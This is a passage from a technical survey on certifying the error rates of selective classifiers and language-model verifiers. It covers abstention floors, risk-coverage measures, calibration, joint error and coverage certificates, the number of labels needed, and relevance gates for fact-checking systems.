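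Kotte measured base error rates for the tasks described in the section on certificates. The averages below cover five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The last two columns are for the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, on one data set per task. All floors are for a 10% target error rate.

| Task | Average base error | Floor | Base error, 72B model | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
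| Extracting names | 46% | 40.0% | 24% (CoNLL, news) | 15.6% |
| Answering questions | 62% | 57.8% | 27% (TriviaQA) | 18.9% |
| Choosing among fixed answers | 42% | 35.6% | 17% (MMLU humanities) | 7.8% |
| Extracting structured fields | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These base rates are estimates. With 1,000 labelled cases and δ = 10%, Kotte's correction lowers a floor computed for a 10% target by 4.3 points.

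High base error, which Kotte blames for the scarcity of certificates at strict targets, explains only part of it. The 72B model got no certificate on CoNLL at a 10% target, although an abstention floor of 15.6% would have let it answer 84% of cases. The more likely obstacle is the quality of the scores. Kotte had only two for this model, both computed from word probabilities, and on CoNLL they separated good outputs from bad ones little better than chance.

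The smaller Qwen models show both effects on TriviaQA. The table gives test results for a 20% target with the best available score, and the last column applies the floor formula to the error rate each model actually reached.

| Model size | Base error | Withheld | Selective error | Floor for that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 55% | 64% | 18% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 45% | 49% | 16% | 35% |
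| 14 billion | 34% | 27% | 16% | 21% |

The larger models had lower floors and also came closer to them. The distance above the floor fell from 19 points to about 6.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate a score achieves at each threshold. To draw it, the engineer sorts labelled cases from highest to lowest score and plots the error rate among the top 1%, the top 2%, and so on up to all of them. With a perfect ranking, the error rate stays at zero up to a coverage of 1 − μ, where the correct answers run out, and then rises to μ at full coverage. The curve crosses the target α exactly where abstention equals the floor.

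*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective-classification gap as the vertical distance between the real curve and the perfect one. The fact-checker's gap at 60% coverage is 5 points, because 5% of its accepted verdicts are wrong and a perfect ranking would accept no wrong ones.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, where smaller is better. This area depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. A worthless score on a model with a 5% base error rate has an area of 0.05, because the selective error is 5% at every coverage. A perfect score on a model with a 40% base error rate has an area of 0.094, so the worthless score gets the better result.

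The excess area is the area under a score's curve minus the area under the perfect score's curve for the same model. On the model with 5% error, the perfect score has an excess area of zero and the worthless score has 0.049. The excess area still depends on the model's accuracy. On the model with 40% error, a worthless score has an excess area of 0.31, about six times as large.

Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for any worthless score, but it weights all such pairs equally, while meeting a strict target depends mostly on errors near the top of the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot note that AUROC and area can therefore rank scores differently. Someone with a fixed target needs to know the coverage at that target. None of these measures gives it, and neither does the average joint error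 that Traub and colleagues prefer.

### How much a better score helps

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, reports coverage at fixed error rates. The study had five small language models answer multiple-choice questions and then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. The probability of "True" was the score. One alternative was the model's confidence in its chosen option based on the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). The other used the total log-probability, which can favour a different option, so its results partly concern different answers. ARC-Challenge consists of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

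| Data set | Score | Coverage at 10% error | Coverage at 20% error | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 0.9% | 2.6% | 36.9% |
| | Self-check | 46.3% | 66.6% | 27.1% |
| | Total log-probability | 33.4% | 67.9% | 23.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 0.4% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| | Self-check | 0.3% | 0.9% | 39.5% |
| | Total log-probability | 11.8% | 35.1% | 37.5% |

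On ARC-Challenge, the self-check and the average log-probability scored the same answers, so the rise in coverage from 0.9% to 46.3% comes entirely from ranking them differently. The model got 40% of those answers wrong, so no score could have exceeded 67% coverage at 10% error. However, the average log-probability was a weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.555. The total log-probability reached 33.4% coverage without a second query to the model.

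On ARC-Challenge, the self-check and the total log-probability had nearly equal areas under their curves, at 0.143 and 0.154. But their coverage differed by 13 percentage points at 10% error, and their ranking by coverage was reversed at 20% error.

On TruthfulQA, the self-check lowered the error at 80% coverage by about 5 points but did not help at strict targets. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the experiment does not test this explanation. The self-check of the smallest model, TinyLlama, had an AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it usually gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. All the coverage figures were measured on the test questions and do not include the margin that a certificate would need.

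Some scores fail at strict targets because too many cases tie for the most confident score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, even when they are all wrong. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model gave many zero-entropy answers on TriviaQA, and no entropy threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. If 15% of them are wrong, the selective error is 15% at the strictest threshold that lets the model answer any questions.

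With entropy-based scores, the eight-billion-parameter Ministral model could not get below 15% error at any useful coverage on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Phillips and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. Combining the probe with entropy lowered the attainable error because the probe gave different scores to answers with tied entropy scores.

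Neither score was always better. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for a Llama model (0.884 against 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen (0.844 against 0.888). Combining the two scores generally improved the risk–coverage curve, but on the hardest medical questions it did not reliably bring semantic entropy's error rates closer to their targets. The probe needs labelled answers for training in addition to the calibration set.

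### Why honest probabilities do little for coverage

Engineers often try to improve a confidence score by calibrating its probabilities. A correction that keeps the cases in the same order, such as halving every score, does not change the risk–coverage curve. Histogram binning can make the curve worse because it gives all the cases in a bin the same value.

The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With three or more categories, this can change how inputs rank by their top probability. Suppose a network gives one image 69% and 31% for its two most likely categories, and another image 79%, 10.5% and 10.5%. A temperature of 2 turns the top probabilities into 60% and 58%, so the first image now ranks higher. With only two possible verdicts, such as "supported" and "unsupported", temperature scaling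 can't change the ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the excess area almost unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the excess area most, because it reordered the cases. Phalod found that in some settings the self-check improved the ranking but its probabilities became less well calibrated.

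Rabanser and Papernot also break the gap at a given coverage into five sources:

- noise, where the input does not determine the right answer
- limits of the model, which may miss the best available prediction
- ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases
- sampling error from a finite test set
- imperfect training and distribution shift

Their theorem bounds the gap from above by the sum of these terms. As printed, the bound can fail because the term for model limits compares the classifier with the probability of one fixed label instead of the best prediction. Suppose 30% of a set of indistinguishable claims are supported and a classifier calls them all "supported". At 30% coverage the true gap is 70 points, but the terms add up to 30. Comparing with the best prediction fixes the bound, though the terms still overlap and can't divide the gap exactly. If the input always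 determines the right answer, the gap in the whole population equals the ranking error.

In the experiments, gaps were larger with noisier labels and with smaller networks. Part of the effect of network size may be due to the measure, excess area, which depends on base error.

### Choosing the target

The floor shows how much coverage a user must give up to reach a target error rate, but the right target depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer a case whenever its chance of error is below the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong verdict costs $100 and a human review costs $10, that threshold is 10%. The system should therefore answer a claim with a 7% chance of error, because answering costs $7 on average, compared with $10 for review.

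Chow's limit applies to the riskiest case the system answers, so the average error among its answers is lower. Kotte nevertheless recommends using this ratio as the target for selective error. Suppose the chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 40% across 1,000 claims, and the system can estimate it exactly for each claim.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective error | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
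|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 20% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Selective error of 10% | 50% | 10% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Chow's rule | 25% | 5% | $1,250 | $7,500 | $8,750 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | – | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A selective error of 10% saves nothing compared with reviewing every claim, whatever the distribution of risks, because the average answer then costs exactly as much as a review. To save money, a user has to set the target below the cost ratio.

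Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, unlike the methods that limit selective error. An engineer who has only a confidence ranking can add up the losses from errors and abstentions on labelled cases at each threshold, then pick the threshold with the lowest total. The selective error at that threshold can serve as her target, provided she certifies it on other data.

### Certifying error, coverage and utility together

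An error certificate does not promise that the system will answer often enough to be worth running. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* adds limits on coverage and on utility, which it defines as the average value of the answers given minus the average cost of abstaining. The engineer first uses separate data to fix a list of candidate settings, a target error, a minimum coverage and δ. For each candidate, the method then computes three limits from the certification set:

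1. An empirical Bernstein upper limit on the running total from the section on conformal methods, in which each answer contributes its loss minus α. The candidate passes if the limit is zero or less.
2. A Clopper–Pearson lower limit on coverage, which has to reach the minimum.
3. A lower limit on utility.

The method returns the candidate with the highest utility limit among those that pass the first two tests, or reports that none qualifies. All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ, so choosing among the candidates doesn't invalidate the limits.

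If every answer has the same value v and every abstention has the same penalty c, utility is p(v + c) − c, which depends only on the coverage p. The utility limit therefore adds information only when some answers are worth more than others. The value of an answer can't be negative in this framework, so the framework accounts for the harm done by errors through the error limit.

On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, a network assigned a category to every pixel, and the loss was the share of pixels it got wrong. With a 10% target and 4,000 certification images, the method certified 22.1% coverage, while a Hoeffding-based comparison certified nothing. The utility was at least 0.199 and within 0.062 of the best candidate that passed. These figures are medians over the 29 of 30 random splits that produced a certificate. A further theorem compares the result with the best of all candidates whose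 error is below the target by a set margin. That margin was about 0.71, which is larger than the 0.10 target, so no candidate could qualify.

On ImageNet, with a 5% target and 33,000 certification images, the certified coverage was 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks. The networks' accuracies ranged only from 80.8% to 82.3%, so base error can't explain the large difference in coverage. A stronger Hoeffding comparison gave the same three coverage figures, which suggests that the most lenient gate on the candidate list limited coverage. The joint method did certify more of the stricter gates. For the first network, it certified 21 candidates, while the Hoeffding comparison certified 7.

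The Bernstein bound certified less coverage than the Hoeffding comparison on ADE20K, another image-labelling set, where the loss was yes-or-no and there were only 1,500 certification images. The gap was 4.3 points with one network and 10.7 with another. The Bernstein bound's extra term outweighed its benefit there, as it did in Kotte's experiments with looser targets. When errors are yes-or-no, an engineer can instead divide δ between two exact binomial limits, one for selective error and one for coverage.

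## How many labelled examples does a useful guarantee need?

The image experiments in the last section used thousands of labelled cases. An engineer may have only a hundred if a mathematician or a doctor has to check each one by hand. Balaji studied certificates based on calibration sets of about that size, using seven open language models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded solutions. The calibration problems came from GSM8K, whose answers software can grade, but he used only 67 to 158 problems per model to match the size of a hand-graded set.

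### The certification floor

Even if every accepted case is right, a certificate needs a minimum number of them, as the section on certificates showed for a 5% target. For m cases and G thresholds tested with a union bound, (1−α)^m must be at most δ/G, so

m ≥ ln(G/δ) / −ln(1−α).

Balaji calls the smallest such m the certification floor. With δ = 10%, the floors are:

| Target | One threshold | 20 thresholds |
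|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 104 |
| 2% | 114 | 263 |
| 1% | 230 | 528 |

Halving the target error rate roughly doubles the minimum number of labelled examples. Testing 20 thresholds instead of one multiplies the minimum by about 2.3. Halving δ from 10% to 5% raises it by only about 30% for one threshold.

These numbers apply only if none of the accepted cases are wrong, which is unlikely with a real score. If 5% of the accepted cases are wrong, certifying a 10% error target with 20 thresholds takes about 195 accepted cases, more than any of Balaji's calibration sets contained.

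The floor is hard to reach even with his most accurate models. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of problems wrong and had 74 calibration problems. To certify even a 9% error rate, a score had to keep all of the roughly seven errors out of its top 58 problems. A score based on word probabilities, with an AUC of 0.61, produced a certificate in 2% of calibration draws.

### What the small calibration sets could certify

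Balaji compared five scores. One used word probabilities, two decoded the model's internal activations into words at each step, and one measured the geometry of the written steps. The fifth was a linear probe of the activations. The table gives the probe's results with 20 thresholds and a target of three quarters of the base error rate.

| Model | Base error | Calibration problems | Draws with a certificate | Average coverage |
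|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 64% | 158 | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16% | 154 | 62% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34% | 67 | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 78 | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 71 | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 153 | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 74 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The probe was the best score, covering about three times as many cases as word probabilities at this target. At a fixed 5% target, no score covered more than about 0.1% of cases on any model. Four of the seven calibration sets had fewer than the minimum of 104 examples.

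When the target error rate equalled the base error rate, coverage followed the score's AUC (rank correlation 0.79) more closely than the model's accuracy. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits how a certificate is calculated, since errors that score below the threshold don't count against it.

### A floor for batches

Conformal selection also needs enough labelled examples, because their number limits how small its p-values can be. Balaji used the version that compares each output only with calibration cases whose outputs were wrong. With 25 such cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/26, or 3.8%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts k outputs from a batch of m only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. At a target of α = 10%, k/m must therefore be at least 1/(0.10 × 26), so the procedure accepts either at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing.

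This makes an accurate model harder to certify, because such a model makes fewer calibration errors and a target below its base error rate has to be stricter. Qwen3-8B had six or seven calibration errors on average, so the minimum was larger than the whole batch and the procedure could not accept anything. Across the seven models, with targets equal to the base error rate, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of draws. It worked reliably only for the weakest model, which had 108 calibration errors.

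However, much of this difficulty comes from the choice of p-value. The version that counts only wrong cases is very strict, for the reasons given in the section on batches. Jin and Candès recommend a version that divides by the whole calibration set plus one, which lowers the minimum share to 1/(α(n+1)), or about 15% of the batch for Qwen3-8B. An accurate model still needs more labels because its targets are stricter, but making few errors no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

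Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, derived the same limit for the recommended version. They wanted to select safe guides, the short RNA sequences that direct a gene-editing enzyme, but the standard data set contains only ten. With seven or fewer of those for calibration, the smallest p-value is at least 12.5%, so no guide can be accepted at a 10% target. They calculate that accepting only one guide from a pool of 2,000 at that target requires 19,999 calibration guides, but 99 would be enough if 200 or more of the 2,000 could be accepted together.

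### When most issued certificates are wrong

The first section introduced what Balaji calls validity by abstention. If a procedure issues a certificate with probability P, the guarantee ensures only that an issued certificate is wrong with probability at most δ/P.

Suppose a threshold fixed in advance has a true selective error of 6%, and the target is 5%. With 45 accepted cases, the certificate is issued only if there are no errors, which happens in 6.2% of samples. That is within the permitted 10%, even though every certificate issued for this threshold is wrong.

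The relation is the same as the one between joint and selective error, except that calibration draws replace cases. *ProbeID* (2026), a paper on checking the identity of software tools that AI agents use, derives the relation for single decisions.

The first section gave one result from Balaji's simulation. The table sets it beside four others, all with 20 thresholds and δ = 10%.

| Base error | AUC | Calibration cases | Target | Draws with a certificate | Wrong among those issued | Wrong among all draws |
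|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 15% | 0.27% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% | 0.26% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% | 0.25% |

The last row shows why the failures cluster. At an 11% target, a certificate requires at least 46 error-free cases, which is the top 59% of the calibration set. In this simulated population, the true error rate of the top 59% is itself about 11%, so any certificate the procedure can issue has a true error rate close to the target or above it. The overshoots were mostly small for the same reason. A typical wrong certificate in that row had a true error rate of about 12%. The worst cases came from a setting that produced only two certificates in 20,000 draws. Both were wrong, with true error rates 54% and 63% above the target.

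This is all consistent with the guarantee, because the failure rate over all draws never exceeded 0.3%. A team that calibrates many different systems would rarely hold a wrong certificate, because the settings where most certificates are wrong seldom produce a certificate at all. The risk is greatest for a team that has a barely attainable target and keeps drawing new samples until one passes.

Reporting how often calibration succeeds would let readers judge the risk that an issued certificate is wrong. One version of the proof-checking judge in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* obtained a certificate in 12 of 20 random partitions. If the true rate is close to that 60%, the risk is at most about 1.7δ.

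### Starting at the floor

A procedure that succeeds more often has a tighter limit on its wrong certificates. Balaji's fixed-sequence procedure, described in the section on certificates, succeeds more often because it tests thresholds at the full δ and skips those that accept too few cases to pass.

In the simulated setting with 154 calibration cases, a 12% target and an AUC of 0.82, a single test needs at least 19 accepted cases. The procedure starts at four times that number, with a threshold that accepts about 77 cases and can pass with up to five errors. If it passes, the procedure tests the threshold that accepts 52% of cases, then 54%, and so on until a test fails. The procedure obtained a certificate in 85% of draws and averaged 64% coverage, compared with 55% and 32% for the union bound.

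For the GSM8K problems, Balaji also separated the sources of the gain reported earlier, at a target of three quarters of the base error:

| Procedure | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Union bound, 20 thresholds | 5% |
| Union bound, 5 thresholds | 7% |
| One threshold at the starting point | 10% |
| Full sequence from the starting point | 16% |

The choice of multiple affects coverage. With the target equal to the base error, starting at the floor itself gave 13% coverage, below the union bound's 21%.

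Other researchers have rejected fixed sequences. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studies agreement among medical language models, uses a union bound because one wrong answer among the few highest-scoring questions would end the sequence. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, found that a sequence starting at the strictest threshold stopped at its first step in 15 of 18 runs. Both objections concern sequences that start with very few accepted cases, the problem Balaji's starting rule addresses.

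Syed and Yasaei also measured the effect of using a long list of thresholds. Their system silences heart-rhythm alarms that it classifies as false, and an error is a silenced alarm that was genuine. They first declared a list of 885 combinations of two thresholds. With a 5% target, δ = 5% and roughly 800 labelled alarms for the certificate, only 1 of 15 runs succeeded. With a list of 30 thresholds on one score, 7 runs succeeded. When they used separate data to choose both the list and the final threshold, and then ran a single test, 8 runs succeeded. They devised that last rule after seeing the long list fail, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the formula for the floor implies that testing fewer thresholds helps.

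### Labels and ranking quality

Balaji simulated larger calibration sets for a model with a 16% base error and a 12% target error. With an AUC of 0.76, his procedure issued a certificate in most draws once the set had about 200 problems, and it covered half of the solutions at about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, it covered less than half even at 3,000 problems. Unlimited labels would allow about 88% coverage at the higher AUC and 72% at the lower. A weaker score therefore lowers the best possible coverage and requires far more labels to get near it.

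An accurate image classifier needs fewer. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a gate based on the spread of the predicted probabilities met a 5% target with the following coverage:

| Calibration images | Test coverage |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

The first 250 labels provided most of the coverage. However, two scores in the same study that were more elaborate could not certify the target at all with 250 images.

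Very strict targets still need many labelled examples. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested 23 rules for deciding when a language model should answer, with δ = 5%. In this set-up, certifying an error rate of 1.5% takes at least 406 answers, even if none contains an error. A 1% target takes at least 611, and a 0.5% target at least 1,224. The paper obtained a certificate in 10 of 20 repeats at 1.5%, in 5 at 1%, and in none at 0.5%.

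### Getting more from each label

The easiest way to reduce labelling is to fix a threshold in advance and label only cases that pass it, since the binomial limit uses no others. An engineer can score 1,000 new claims, see that 600 pass, and label only those or a random sample of them. With a fixed sequence of tests, she can also label fewer cases by working down from the highest scores and stopping when a test fails.

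*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies this to power grids. A fast model picks out simulated equipment failures that can skip a full check, and a random audit checks some of those. Because the audit samples the cases that the guarantee covers, the proof needs no assumption about where they came from.

In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of checks needed in a different setting. Their systems return the top few items from a ranked list, such as passages or candidate solutions, and guarantee a minimum chance that at least one is acceptable. Each list's calibration score is the rank of its first acceptable item. These ranks are sorted, and one of them becomes the conformal threshold. Finding every rank can require checking many items in some lists.

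Their method checks the first item on every list, then the second item on every list still unresolved, and so on until the threshold can no longer change. In their example, the rule must cover four of five lists, and four of the lists have their first acceptable item at ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2. Once the method has checked the second items, the threshold must be two, wherever the first acceptable item on the fifth list is. This takes 9 checks instead of 17 and gives the same threshold.

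The table compares the method with searching one list at a time and stopping as soon as the threshold is certain.

| Task | Set coverage | Checks saved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving passages | 80% | 33% |
| Math solutions, one-billion-parameter Llama | 80% | 74% |
| Math solutions, three-billion-parameter Llama | 80% | 82% |
| Model configurations, random order | 90% | 15% |
| Model configurations, learned order | 90% | 59% |

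The savings shrink when the threshold lies deeper in the lists. At 90% set coverage, the one-billion-parameter model's saving fell to 12%. Yu and colleagues also assume that every check is correct. Most importantly for a verifier, their guarantee is for set coverage, so it does not limit the selective error.

The same idea works, though, for a gate that uses conformal risk control to limit joint error. If the rule allows four confident errors, as in the earlier example with 99 cases, an engineer who labels from the highest score downward can stop at the fifth error, because no label below it can change the threshold.

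An engineer who repeats an ordinary binomial test as labels arrive, and stops at the first pass, raises her chance of a false certificate, just as she does by searching several thresholds. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends e-values because they remain valid whenever she stops. The betting test from the section on certificates is one example. At the largest permitted stake, 45 right answers turn one dollar into just over ten, which certifies a 5% target, but a single error loses all the money. Smaller stakes leave some money after an error but take longer to reach ten dollars. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) combines such a test with random selection of cases to label, in which more informative cases are more likely to be chosen.

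Predictions can also replace some labels. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses a model to label unlabelled cases and a few true labels to correct for the model's mistakes. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) adds synthetic cases but requires an extra error tolerance, which the user sets. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to choose which cases to label and to reduce the variance of the error estimate.

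The gain depends on the data. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) found that choosing cases well made error estimates up to nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, with 200 labels, the figure was 1.6. These gains are in estimating an error rate, but a certificate also needs a bound that is valid for how the engineer chose the cases. The binomial limit is not valid if she favoured likely errors.

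### Planning a calibration set

Suppose the fact-checker's engineer wants a selective error of at most 10%, with δ = 10%. From earlier data she expects her gate to answer 60% of claims and get 5% of those wrong. With one threshold fixed in advance, her chances are:

| Accepted claims labelled | Errors allowed | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 32% |
| 78 | 4 | 65% |
| 200 | 14 | 92% |

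The floor of 22 is therefore a poor budget, even though the gate's true error rate is only half the target. She can plan the work as follows:

1. Estimate the base error rate and the AUC on training data. A target at or above the base error rate needs no gate.
2. Choose the score before calibrating, because this choice uses up labels too. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compared candidate models by their average joint error in 108 conditions. Labelling 20% of the cases was too little to identify the best model with certainty in at least 96 of them.
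3. Fix one threshold, or a short sequence that starts well above the floor.
4. Find how many accepted cases give a good chance of a certificate at the expected error rate, and divide by the expected coverage. For 200 accepted claims at 60% coverage, she has to collect about 333 claims, but only the 200 need labels.
5. Simulate the whole procedure before paying for any labels. Balaji's forecasts of how often a certificate would appear were off by 10 percentage points on average at three quarters of the base error, but they ranked the 21 combinations of model and score well. If the forecast is near or below δ, she should change the target or the score.
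6. Fix the number of labels in advance, or use a test that allows early stopping. Report the forecast chance of a certificate next to the coverage.
7. If the test fails, compare the observed error rate with the target. Syed and Yasaei call a failure sample-limited when the observed rate is below the target but the upper limit is not, and they project the number of labels that would fix it. For their list of 885 combinations, that was about 800 alarms at a 10% target and 4,000 at 5%. If the observed rate is itself above the target, she probably needs a better score or a more accurate model. Any second attempt needs fresh labels and its own share of δ.

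## Can a relevance score decide when a verifier should answer?

Most of the gates described so far use a score that reflects the system's confidence in its answer. However, a fact-checker that looks up its own evidence may confidently answer "supported" or "refuted" even when the passages it finds do not settle the claim. One remedy is a relevance gate, which lets the fact-checker answer only if the best passage has a relevance score at or above a threshold. This score is usually already available because search systems use it to rank passages. An embedding model turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the texts are about similar things.

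### Verdicts without evidence

Language models sometimes give verdicts when the evidence is missing. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) took 300 real claims from fact-checking organisations and replaced the evidence recorded for each one with passages written for other claims on related topics. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may be legitimate, because a passage can happen to bear on the claim or a model may already know the answer, so Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat the figure as a clean error rate.

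Retrieval can also make a model less likely to abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved passages but only 52% with them. For GPT-4o, the rate barely changed, from 34% to 31%.

Training can make the problem much worse. Fact-checking data sets include claims labelled "not enough information", and their builders must choose what evidence to attach to these claims. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, compared several choices on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The choices ranged from the easiest, a placeholder stating that there is no evidence, to harder ones such as a near miss, a passage that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on different versions of the data and fine-tuned the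 larger Qwen2.5-7B on some of them. The table gives the share of 54 test claims that each model correctly labelled "not enough information". Human annotators had confirmed that the evidence for all 54 was related but insufficient.

| Training examples of "not enough information" | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | – | 96% |
| Placeholders | 0% | 1% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% | – |
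| Near misses | 69% | – |
| Near misses and cited but inconclusive sentences | 77% | 90% |
| All five kinds | 92% | 86% |

The placeholder-trained DeBERTa had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1.0 on test claims with placeholders, but 0.0 on related but insufficient evidence, as did all five training runs and two other small models. It gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3% on the 54 claims, so a confidence threshold would probably have let many of these errors through. Unrelated passages were not much better as training examples, because a model trained on them learns to detect a change of topic. The DeBERTa trained on them called 57% of the 54 claims "supported". Qwen's 96% without training overstates its ability, because it gave the correct label for these claims to 45% of all test claims when only 34.5% should have had it.

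The same choice matters for calibration, because an error bound calibrated on placeholders applies only to future cases with placeholders, and a search engine nearly always returns something. Calibration cases should therefore use passages returned by the system's own search. People also have to check these cases, because 11% of 250 SciFact examples chosen as probably insufficient turned out to support or refute the claim, or to be ambiguous or invalid.

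### Relevance, sufficiency and truth

Evidence is relevant if it is about the same subject as the claim, and sufficient if it settles the claim. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows a real flood but names the wrong city and year. The footage is highly relevant to the claim, but only a report from the stated place and date can confirm or refute it.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Neither sentence mentions a country, so a search for the word "France" would not distinguish the two contexts.

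Sufficiency also depends on the evidence as a whole. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *SURE-RAG* that a question may need two facts from two passages. If a system scores each passage separately and keeps the highest score, one good passage can hide the fact that the other is missing. If it averages the scores, several neutral passages can dilute one that clearly refutes the answer.

Sufficient evidence can still be false. Joren and colleagues' definition deliberately allows a context that contains a wrong answer, because a deployed system has no correct answer to check it against. For example, an outdated page that gives last year's speed limit is relevant and sufficient, but the verdict based on it is wrong.

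Conversely, language models in their tests answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient, sometimes because the question had only two possible answers and sometimes because the model remembered the missing fact from training. An engineer therefore has to decide whether a correct verdict on insufficient evidence counts as an error. A reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true would say no, but one who intends to cite the evidence would say yes. The calibration labels have to follow that decision, because the guarantee applies to errors as the labels define them.

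### Calibrating on questions the evidence can answer

An engineer can set the relevance threshold from several kinds of labelled cases, and each gives a different guarantee.

| Calibration cases | What the method bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the evidence can answer | Share of such questions refused | Wrong answers |
| Questions with irrelevant evidence | Share of such questions that pass | Other errors, and the mix of cases that pass |
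| Gated answers labelled right or wrong | Selective error | Share of answerable questions refused |

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, built a question-answering system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-power computer, with no network connection. Its collection held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. Of the 300 questions they asked it, 100 had an answer in the collection. Another 100 were on-topic unanswerable questions, each about a passage in the collection that did not contain the answer. The remaining 100 were about seven articles left out of the collection.

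The gate refused a question when the cosine similarity of its best passage fell below a threshold. The threshold was set to refuse at most 10% of answerable questions. Among the scores of the n answerable questions in a calibration half, it was the one whose rank from the bottom was 0.1 × (n + 1), rounded down. With 50 answerable questions, this is the fifth-lowest score. By the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, a new answerable question falls below it with probability 5/51, or 9.8%. The table gives the share of questions that passed, averaged over 2,000 random splits.

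| Type of question | Average similarity | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 91% |
| On-topic but unanswerable | 0.56 | 72% |
| Outside the collection | 0.44 | 12% |

The gate rejected 88% of the questions outside the collection but only 28% of the on-topic unanswerable ones. The AUROC against answerable questions was 0.97 for questions outside the collection and 0.68 for on-topic unanswerable ones.

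With 100 questions of each type, 91 + 72 + 12 = 175 pass the gate, and 84 of those have no answer in the evidence. That is 48% of the questions that pass, although the gate meets its guarantee. The guarantee says nothing about these 84 because unanswerable questions played no part in setting the threshold. Even a random score would meet it, by passing about 90% of every type. (The labels are not perfect, since another passage in the collection might answer some of the "unanswerable" questions.)

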